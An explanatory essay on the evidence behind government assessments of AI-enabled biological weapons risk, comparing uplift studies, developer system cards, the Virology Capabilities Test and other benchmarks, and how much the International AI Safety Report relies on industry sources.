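# The evidence behind government conclusions on AI-enabled biological risk

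## Who assesses the risk, and what counts as evidence

A biological weapon is a toxin or a pathogen, such as a bacterium or virus, that someone releases on purpose to cause disease, death or incapacitation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development. Later attacks by small groups and individuals, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, drew attention to people outside state programmes.

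Since 2023 governments have asked whether general-purpose AI (models that answer questions, write text and code, and handle many other tasks) makes it easier for such people to succeed. Several official bodies now think it may. Their evidence consists of tests set for the models, safety reports by the companies that build them, trials with volunteers, records of how customers use the products, expert opinion and secret intelligence. These sources differ a good deal in what they can show and in how much of them outsiders can inspect.

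### From information to a weapon

Making a biological weapon involves several stages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early research, uses an outline of these stages that Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published in 2020. Someone with a malicious intention forms a biological idea and turns it into data, such as the genome of a pathogen. They then have to turn the data into a living organism, grow and test it, and disperse it where it will do harm. This requires information, laboratory skill, materials and equipment, a way to produce enough of the organism, and a means of delivery.

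A chatbot helps most obviously by providing information. Peppin and colleagues point out that information usually matters early in the process, and that no harm follows until somebody has physically made the material and released it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have both the necessary skills and access to the materials.

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has one chance in a thousand of getting the laboratory work right, and that a chatbot raises the chance of finding the correct information from 20% to 80%. If nothing else changes, the overall chance of success quadruples but stays below one in a thousand. But if AI makes success 1.5 times as likely at each of five steps, the overall chance grows more than sevenfold, although a test of any single step would find only a modest gain.

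Experts disagree about which of these accounts is more accurate. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now troubleshoot failed experiments as well as look up information, and supply some of the tacit knowledge that people normally gain only through laboratory work. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also operate specialised biological design software for a user. But some experts the report cites argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Most tests cover one tool at a time, whereas a real attempt might combine several, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

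So a finding about one step applies only to that step. A written exam measures what people know, and a trial in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle real biological materials) measures whether they can carry out a procedure. Neither shows much about whether the same people could buy what they need without attracting notice, or deliver what they made.

### The bodies and their conclusions

The International AI Safety Report is the most international of the assessments. Governments launched it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gives only technical feedback on the draft. The writers decide the final text, so a country's presence on the panel does not mean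 that its government endorses the report. Industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also see drafts. The writers synthesise existing research, some of it by AI developers themselves, so their conclusions can be no firmer than the research they draw on.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, does its own testing of AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading systems, the newest from October 2025. The methods include question sets, long written tasks, experiments with human users, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help and judge its answers. AISI also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so the two are not fully separate. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

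The United States also has advisory commissions. One, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, concluded in January 2024 that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". It reasoned, as quoted by Peppin and colleagues, that the models offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. The commission limited this conclusion to the models of the time.

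Intelligence services publish the least. In its March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) states that the threats from chemical and biological warfare capabilities "continue to grow", but this refers to such weapons in general, not to AI in particular. In the foreword, it offers policymakers more detail in a classified setting. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, speaks publicly mainly through its director general.

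These bodies now draw fairly modest conclusions. Bengio and colleagues hold that general-purpose AI can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological weapons, but that its effect on the actual risk remains substantially uncertain. AISI judges that some of the barriers that restricted risky research to trained specialists are eroding. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that MI5's head warned in October 2026 that AI could help make destructive bioweapons, a potential not yet realised.

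That is still a clear move from the American commission's position of January 2024, and from the view of Peppin and colleagues, who found at the end of that year that the available evidence did not support the popular concern. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite newer tests and controlled studies suggesting that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, though they wanted larger studies to confirm it. Part of the explanation is that the models had changed, and findings about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, did not cover its successors.

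### What the measurements measure

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with a baseline, such as the internet alone. A study without a baseline cannot measure it. In 2023 Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students without scientific training to see how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack, and took the results as a sign that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But every group used a chatbot, so the exercise could not show how much of what the students obtained they would have found with a search engine.

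Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, later corrected this by recruiting 45 participants with varying expertise and randomly assigning their teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They scored each team's plan, and Peppin and colleagues report that the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. An experiment that compares a group given AI with a control group without it is called an uplift study. This result does not prove that the uplift was zero, because a sample of 45 people working in teams can easily miss a moderate effect. Uplift also depends on who is using the AI, and Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes people who already have expertise more efficient or mainly enables novices.

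Uplift studies take time and money, so much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score models, and sometimes human experts. Testers can quickly rerun it on each new model, which makes it good for tracking trends. But it usually doesn't involve a human user, and a model that answers well may still be of little use to a person who does not know what to ask or cannot put the answer into practice. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

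Developers report both kinds of result, along with red-teaming, in a system card, the document that describes a company's safety tests of a new model. (Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report".) The tests help the company decide whether to add safeguards. Each large developer has defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said it will add them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" level for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm".

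Added safeguards often reflect remaining doubt about what a model can do, rather than tests that found a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help a novice. OpenAI described its own step as precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence.

Doubt of this sort is hard to remove because researchers cannot run the most direct experiment, which would be to ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Even a much more limited study may inadvertently break national security law or the weapons conventions. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless laboratory or planning tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues give culturing low-risk bacteria and synthesising pharmaceuticals as examples. How well the results apply to the dangerous task depends on how closely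 the proxy resembles it in difficulty and in the kind of help a model gives, and nobody can check this by running the dangerous task for comparison.

A detailed account of where a model helped with a dangerous procedure may be an information hazard, which is true information that could cause harm if published. Some testers therefore publish only a summary of their results, and some withhold them altogether.

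### Who produced the evidence, and whether an outsider can check it

Two questions help in weighing this evidence: whether the model's developer or someone independent produced it, and whether an outsider can check it. Developer-supplied evidence includes anything the company paid for or released, even if other people did the work. To check evidence, an outsider needs enough of the data and methods to find a mistake, namely who took part, which model they used, what they had to do, what the comparison was and how the scoring worked. If outsiders cannot see these details, the evidence is non-public, whoever produced it.

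Some independent evidence is open and some is closed, and the same is true of company evidence.

| | An outsider can check it | An outsider cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer-supplied** | A system card that sets out its tests in full | A company trial of which only the headline result is public |
| **Independent** | A research organisation's published study | A state institute's unpublished test, or classified intelligence |

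The RAND study is independent, and because it is published, critics can see and object to the number of participants, the comparison it made and the makeup of the teams. But a table comparing the early studies, by Peppin and colleagues, lists the models RAND tested as "not specified", so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

A system card is public too, but the company chose the tests, ran or commissioned them, and decided what to publish. How much a reader can check depends on what the company published. OpenAI published a good deal of detail in a separate 2024 study of GPT-4. It gave the number of participants (100), their backgrounds (half had doctorates in biology and half were undergraduates) and the baseline for comparison (internet access), and it found no statistically significant uplift. With these details, a sceptic can dispute the sample size rather than rely on OpenAI's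 word.

Anthropic's trial of its Claude 3 model, from the same year, is developer-supplied evidence and largely closed to outsiders. The model card reported "minor uplift" compared with the internet. According to Peppin and colleagues, it did not specify how many people took part or what expertise they had, or make clear whether the difference was statistically significant. The card is public, but outsiders cannot assess the trial behind it. Whether evidence can be checked therefore has to be judged for each finding, not for the document as a whole.

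The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), unlike the developers who publish system cards, does not sell the models it tests, but its results are harder to check than those in a full system card because it uses privately developed question sets. AISI discloses that its biology set has over 280 open-ended questions and that human experts scored 38% on it. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders can follow the general method but cannot examine individual questions to judge whether the marking was too generous. They cannot check classified intelligence either, and even less is disclosed about the methods behind it.

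Independence and openness guard against different failures. A company has a commercial interest in how its model appears, so testing by an institute without that interest is a useful corrective. But an independent tester can still write ambiguous questions or choose a weak comparison group, and such errors tend to come to light only when other people can see the work. Openness also has limits, since a developer could publish one flawless trial and leave out another with less welcome results. Information hazards are sometimes a good reason for secrecy, but they do not make a hidden result more reliable, and readers have to rely on the reputation of whoever reports it.

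Studies published by different organizations may also not be fully independent of one another. Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm, took part in the RAND study, OpenAI's study and Anthropic's trial. The three had different sponsors and tested different people, but a weakness in the firm's approach could have affected them all.

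## What the official reports cite

A report's reference list shows which documents were cited for each claim and who produced them, but not which evidence persuaded the writers. The International AI Safety Report is the best place to start because it gives a numbered reference for almost every factual claim and marks the references that come from industry. Section 2.1.4 covers biological and chemical risks in seven of the report's more than 200 pages.

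### How much comes from industry

Bengio and colleagues mark "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. Just before the reference list, they define these as papers published by a for-profit AI company, or papers with more than half of their authors affiliated with such a company. University research, think-tank reports, government documents and journalism normally have no asterisk.

Section 2.1.4 cites 81 different documents, including those in boxes and captions. Eighteen of them (22%) have an asterisk, so by this measure industry looks like a fairly minor contributor. The section is a small part of the full report, which has 1,451 references according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the report by a University of Virginia author.

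But a count of documents gives a paper cited once the same weight as one cited repeatedly. Counting every citation separately gives 116, of which 39 (34%) are to starred documents. Eight of the 18 starred documents are system cards, and these receive 25 of the 39 citations. The most cited document in the section is reference 33, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with eight citations. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark by Jasper Götting and colleagues that has no asterisk, is second, with four.

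The other ten starred documents include the announcements in which OpenAI and Anthropic updated their policies on capability thresholds, two company documents about biological safeguards, OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, and several papers on AI systems for scientific research. Fourteen of the 18 starred documents list Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as author or publisher, so "industry" here refers mostly to these three companies.

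### The claims that depend on company documents

Near the start of the section, the writers report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. They cite five starred references: two system cards from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. These are the right sources for a claim about company decisions, since only the company knows why it acted, but they are much weaker evidence of what the models can do.

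The claim also combines three different situations, which a box shortly afterwards describes separately. Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI called its approach precautionary. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert under Google DeepMind's own framework, and the company added safeguards in response. All five citations in the box also have an asterisk.

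The section's most striking graph relies on data from the same companies. It tracks the best model score to date, as a percentage of the experts' score, on several benchmarks resembling tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons. On a range of these benchmarks, the best models come close to the experts or outperform them. The data come from four documents, all starred: OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check a data point, a reader has to rely on a developer's description of how it tested its own model.

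There is less evidence on uplift. Bengio and colleagues cite four documents. Two are the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024, which found little or no effect, and a third announces a study that had not yet produced results. The fourth, which they call a "recently published real-world uplift study", is the only one with a positive finding. It found that AI without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. The sentence citing it marks the study with an asterisk as industry work but does not name the company. The reference list, some 90 pages later, identifies it as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card.

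That card is also the only source for the claim that AI lets novices find and interpret relevant information faster than internet searches do. The writers cite it again when they summarise what had changed since their first edition. There they suggest that AI can give substantially more help than the internet alone, citing the Claude Opus 4 card, OpenAI's card for its older o1 model, and the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has no asterisk, but it is a benchmark, not an uplift study.

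### Why 22% understates the dependence

Of the 81 documents cited in section 2.1.4, 44 first appear in passages on AI's benefits for medicine, on specialised biological design tools, or on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks. These documents are reasonable to cite, but a paper on how viruses spread indoors, for example, has no bearing on whether a chatbot helps a novice. Four of the 44 have an asterisk, compared with 14 of the other 37.

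The share rises again in the passages directly about what general-purpose AI adds to weapons development. Half of the 26 citations in those passages and their figures are to starred documents.

| What is counted | Total | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the whole section | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| Citations in the whole section | 116 | 39 | 34% |
| Documents, without those on medical benefits, specialised tools and defences | 37 | 14 | 38% |
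| Citations in the passages on what general-purpose AI adds | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Citations for the "could not rule out" claim | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Sources of the graph comparing models with experts | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Checking which of the section's claims would still have support without its starred documents shows more about how much a conclusion depends on company evidence than percentages do.

The claim that models have a great deal of relevant biological knowledge would still have support from the Virology Capabilities Test and from a second paper, by Lennart Justen, on several biology benchmarks. The two papers are not fully independent, because Justen also co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has nine authors. The view of some experts that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier would also still have a source, since the writers take it from a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term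 Resilience.

Without the company documents, the only completed uplift study left would be RAND's, which found no significant effect. The strongest statement in the section, that AI may help people substantially more than the internet does, therefore depends on Anthropic's trial of its own model. That does not make the trial wrong. Anthropic had commercial reasons to hope for a reassuring result, although critics could answer that a company also benefits when people see its product as powerful.

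The section cites different sources for its doubts. Three support the statement that novices still face serious obstacles, none marked with an asterisk: the review by Peppin and colleagues, and a book and a journal article on the practical skills that weapons work requires. The book and the article both date from 2014, well before chatbots became widely available, so they can show what made such work difficult in the past but not whether a model that answers questions and interprets photographs now removes some of the difficulty.

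All eight system cards date from 2024 or 2025, so they have an age problem of their own.

### What the asterisk leaves out

The definition is based on who published a paper and where its authors work, not on who funded the research. A university study funded entirely by a developer would have no asterisk, as long as the developer did not publish it or employ more than half of its authors.

Two of the references in Section 2.1.4 come from the Frontier Model Forum, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI industry consortium. One is a brief on how much detail to report about biological safety tests, and the other announces funding for research, including the uplift study that had no results yet. Neither has an asterisk, presumably because the forum is not a for-profit AI company. Counting them as industry sources would raise the total from 18 to 20, or 25% of the references.

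The cut-off at half of the authors can also leave industry involvement unmarked in sceptical papers. The paper by Peppin and colleagues, one of the most sceptical in the section, has no asterisk, although its thirteen authors include Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere.

The asterisks do not show which contractors worked on a study. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 has an asterisk and RAND's study does not, which is correct under the definition, but Gryphon Scientific worked on both.

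The convention also does not mark the writers' own work. At least nine of the 81 documents have an author on the report's writing team. Nicole Wheeler, a specialist in screening synthetic DNA, co-wrote four of them, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience co-wrote two. Götting, Seth Donoughe and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, are listed as informal reviewers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and a panel that excluded everyone who had published on the subject would know much less about it. But some sources without an asterisk still have close ties to the people citing them.

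An asterisk does not indicate a source's quality, since a short company announcement and OpenAI's detailed study of GPT-4 both have one. A reader who dismissed every starred source would discard that study's null result along with evidence for the risk.

Many readers will never see the asterisks. The "could not rule out" claim appears without references both in the list of key developments at the front of the report and in the key points that open the biology section. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* repeats the claim, along with the finding that o3 outperformed 94% of experts, without mentioning which claims come from companies. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026, that independent experts wrote the report. That describes the writers fairly, but much of the evidence available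 to them came from sources that were not independent.

### Who runs the report

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the report. Its secretariat has nine people from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio is affiliated with. The writers decide the final text, but the British government pays some of the staff who support them, and it also studies the risk being assessed.

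AISI's test results do not feature prominently in the biology section, as one might expect them to if that arrangement gave the institute undue influence. None of the 81 documents lists AISI as author or publisher, even though it had released its Frontier AI Trends Report seven weeks earlier. But contributors to the Trends Report co-wrote at least five of the documents. These contributors include Jonas Sandbrink and Sophie Rose, who have both written about the misuse of biology.

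Eighteen organisations reviewed the draft as industry representatives, including the three companies whose system cards the report cites most. Such reviewers are well placed to correct mistakes about their own tests. They also know of results they have not published, which a reference list cannot show.

### Reports built on other evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Trends Report, by contrast, consists mainly of results from the institute's own tests. The biology section has only three footnotes, all citing AISI's own posts on its question sets, long written tasks and checks on automated marking. The reference list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card, but the report does not cite it for any claim about biology. AISI therefore does not repeat developers' figures on biology, although it depends on developers for access to the models, sometimes before their release.

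The British government promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what AI can do in *AI Security Institute – Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which gives the publication date as 18 December 2025. The AI Security Institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI has published its general findings, but outsiders can trace little of the evidence behind them. It pools its results and does not name the models, so nobody can compare its score for a model with the score in that model's system card. It reports that in one experiment, people using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), but it does not give the number of participants. A reader can trace a claim in the International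 AI Safety Report to a source document and judge that document, but can trace these findings only to AISI itself.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, relied mainly on published research for *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Their committee focused on specialised tools trained on biological data and paid much less attention to chatbots. It concluded that these tools could help design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus, and that someone would still have to make any design in a laboratory. Because the committee cited open literature, readers can see where its conclusions have become outdated. Less than a year later, Bengio and colleagues cited a preprint that reported using an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus, though one that infects bacteria and not people.

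This is a sound basis for judging design tools, but it provides little evidence about uplift from general-purpose AI. Because the National Academies and AISI answered different questions, their conclusions can't be read as agreeing or disagreeing about "AI and bioweapons."

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which played down the risk from language models in January 2024, delivered its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. The report is mainly about how the United States can keep ahead of China in biotechnology, with security against misuse as one part of that. The commissioners drew on published sources and on consultations with officials, companies and researchers, and ran no trial of whether AI helps people make weapons. Readers can look up the published sources, but they cannot check what an expert said in a private conversation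 or how representative the view was.

American intelligence agencies cite no sources in their public assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, released the latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026. *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents it as reflecting the insights of the entire intelligence community, but this description doesn't show what any agency knows. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme and highlights its use in combat and its role in economic competition. The assessment also warns about biological weapons in general, but the two points together do not confirm that AI helps people make them.

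MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, connected AI with biological weapons in a warning during his annual threat update on 13 October 2026. Speeches don't come with reference lists, and journalists tend to supply the context. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, published a week later, set the warning beside AISI's findings that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. AISI had reported both findings ten months before the speech. McCallum may have had in mind these findings, newer test results, or intelligence about particular people, and the article doesn't show which.

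The table compares the documents. Its last column covers only publicly available material, since officials may see much more.

| Document | Date | Conclusion | Evidence cited | What a reader can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | AI can provide detailed relevant information; its effect on the actual risk remains uncertain | 81 documents in the biology section, 18 of them marked as industry | The cited papers and system cards, but not the full data behind company trials |
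| Frontier AI Trends Report (UK AI Security Institute) | December 2025 | Some barriers that kept risky research to specialists are eroding | The institute's own tests | Pooled results and general methods, but not the questions, the model names or the details of high-risk tasks |
| *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies) | March 2025 | Specialised tools can help design toxins but not a new virus; laboratory work remains an obstacle | Mainly published research | The report and the research it cites |
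| *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (US biotechnology commission) | April 2025 | The United States must act to stay ahead of China; no measurement of uplift | Published sources and consultations | The report and its published sources, but not the private consultations |
| Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI) | March 2026 | Biological and chemical threats continue to grow; not specific to AI | None shown | The text of the assessment |
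| MI5 director general's annual update (EconoTimes) | October 2026 | AI could change the biological weapons threat | A speech, without a reference list | The public remarks |

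## Benchmarks that compare models with experts

In their pages on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues state twice that a recent AI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. The model was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which o3 answered multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. How much the result means depends on how the test's makers wrote the questions, which experts they tested, and how they calculated the percentage from the model's and the experts' scores.

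### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

According to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (TIME, April 2025), the test's makers came from SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics), the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a university in Brazil. None of the four sells AI models. Neither Chow's article nor the makers' commentary, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), names a funder.

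Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the 322 questions, basing many of them on practical problems from their own experiments. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a web search, and many include an image. In a typical question, a researcher describes how they have been growing a virus and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. The questions cover methods that have medical uses but could also be misused. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can give correct instructions for a weapon.

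Virologists both wrote and reviewed the questions, so the answer key rests largely on their judgement of what would fix a problem. Outsiders can read descriptions of the test and sample questions, but the full set circulates among the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry consortium. Anthropic disclosed this arrangement in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that tracks scores.

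The expert baseline comes from virologists who answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study with several SecureBio co-authors, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Each question listed four to ten statements, and a correct answer had to identify all the true ones. On average, the experts got 22.1% of the questions right, compared with 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.8% for o3.

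Specialists fail almost four questions in five in their own field, and much of the reason is that a question counts as correct only if they judge every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78 to the sixth power, or about 23%. Someone who is right about 87% of the statements would score 43%. So o3's score could be double the experts' even if it was only nine percentage points better at judging a single statement, and "twice as good as experts" would be a poor reading of the scores. This is only a rough illustration, because real errors are not independent.

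The low expert average could also mean that some answers in the key are wrong or idiosyncratic. But the key cannot be mostly arbitrary, because models that had never seen the answers could not then match it as often as they do.

### From a score to "94% of experts"

SecureBio defines a model's percentile as the share of tested experts that it outperforms, so o3's 94% doesn't mean that it answered 94% of the questions correctly. Each expert answered only some of the questions, so for a fair comparison the testers compare the model's accuracy with each expert's on the questions that expert answered. The makers' commentary puts o3 in the 95th percentile, a difference that may be due to rounding.

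A model's rank among experts doesn't show how far its score is from theirs, and each expert's score is a noisy measure of what that person knows. An expert who would get 22% right in the long run but answers only 20 questions will score below 13% or above 31% about one time in three. A model can also outrank most experts while scoring below their average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat 53% of the experts. Chow reports that it scored almost ten points below GPT-4.5, which TakeoverBench lists at 28%, so its score was probably a little below the experts' average. A few strong experts likely pulled that average up.

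The wording changed as the result passed into official documents. The *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that October, compared models with "tested subject experts". In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote "domain experts", which a reader could easily take to mean virologists in general. They also left out the score itself. The model that outranked nearly all the experts still got 56% of the questions wrong, and a novice would find it hard to tell which answers to trust. (Some of the wrong answers may have been mostly right, given the strict marking.)

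The makers sent the result to the major AI developers months before publishing it, so the companies had it long before either edition came out. xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk management framework in February 2025, two months before the public announcement.

### Other biology tests

The VCT result was the most dramatic of several available in spring 2025. According to the makers' commentary, o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols, while experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, a similar but harder test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts averaged 38%. A government writer who had used ProtocolQA as the example would have reported that o3 performed about as well as experts.

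A 2025 RAND benchmarking study by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Lennart Justen, which the International AI Safety Report also cites, compared models across many such tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, combined results from both with figures from developers and other researchers. The analysis used Justen's data for seven public tests, covering general biology, the scientific literature, cloning and laboratory protocols. It used scores and human baselines from Dev and colleagues for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with 1,273 questions on biology. Models were below the expert level on most of the tests in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025.

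The RAND data are a useful addition, given that Justen helped write the VCT. But Ho and Berg think that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz, and they consider the VCT much more informative about practical work. They also doubt that ProtocolQA is realistic, because its makers inserted errors into published protocols, and someone with bad intentions could look up the correct version.

By then many of the tests were saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The practical maximum is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Ho and Berg judged that two of the three most widely used tests were largely saturated in June 2025, with the VCT as the exception.

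RAND returned to the problem a year later in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help show which model is better. The study found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative in this way, but a set of difficult tasks still separated the models. Recent progress was concentrated in those difficult tasks, which in theory are relevant to real-world risks. An average over all the questions would therefore understate how much newer models have improved.

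### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Models' scores on the VCT are still rising, but the comparison with experts has reached its limit. The o1 score in the table comes from TakeoverBench, and SecureBio measured the models from 2026.

| OpenAI model | Date | Score on the VCT | Compared with tested experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | Above 89% of them |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Above 94% of them |
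| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | Above all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | Above all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert who took the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 94% figure was therefore out of date within months of the February 2026 report, and no later model can improve on beating 100% of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

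The newest results are less uniform. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three points over GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct step up in biological ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of the VCT chart.

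SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the GPT-6.2 Astra scores, so the scores measure the model's knowledge rather than how much of it an ordinary customer can get. Leaving out refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the human pathogens test, so its high score there is based only on the small share it answered.

A model may also score well without knowing virology by picking up on shortcuts, such as patterns in how question-writers phrase true and false statements. SecureBio wrote a version of the VCT that is harder to answer using shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result.

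Leaked questions are harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues warn, when discussing cyberattacks, that a benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the model was accidentally trained on the test data. The same applies in biology, and the companies that train the models hold copies of the VCT. Similar scores on the two versions are only partly reassuring, because a revised test may share material with the original. AISI's private question sets offer better protection.

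### What a high score can and cannot show

A good score on the VCT is decent evidence that a model knows things about laboratory virology that are hard to look up and can diagnose a problem from a written description. A series of scores shows whether these abilities are growing. According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but the implications of a good score are "highly ambiguous".

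The comparison is ambiguous partly because the experts' scores understate what they could do in their own laboratories. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally talk to colleagues, look at the cells again and spend days trying things out. The test allowed half an hour at most and didn't let experts consult colleagues. It also banned language models, which made sense because the baseline would otherwise have partly measured the models themselves.

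The comparison also leaves out the person who would use the model. A novice would have to notice that something was wrong, describe it accurately, and act on the advice over weeks of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a randomised trial, gives this as a reason for running experiments with people. Bryce Cai, who works on SecureBio's tests, has called the VCT "pretty limited" because it covers only a single question and answer. In other SecureBio tests, Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, models have to carry out whole tasks on a computer.

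Multiple-choice questions generally don't test the manual skill people learn only by doing, which Ho and Berg call "somatic tacit knowledge". They think sceptics may overstate its importance, since much tacit knowledge can be put into words or pictures, and the VCT was designed to capture that kind. Access to a laboratory and materials is a separate obstacle. Question-and-answer tests can't measure that access or show whether anyone intends harm.

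The VCT's makers draw a much stronger conclusion from it in their commentary. They argue that publicly available AI virologists increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because skills once limited to a few hundred people from top virology programmes could become available to hundreds of millions. This follows only if access to a high-scoring model gives a user roughly the skills of a virologist, which the test did not measure. Ho and Berg's position fits the evidence better. They conclude that existing tests do not strongly show that AI enables amateurs to build biological weapons, but make it plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

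More realistic questions could narrow the gap somewhat. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* is a benchmark of 750 tasks written by experts. In the paper, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticize most biology benchmarks for using narrow questions that test only knowledge, when real research is often ambiguous.

### Why testers keep using them

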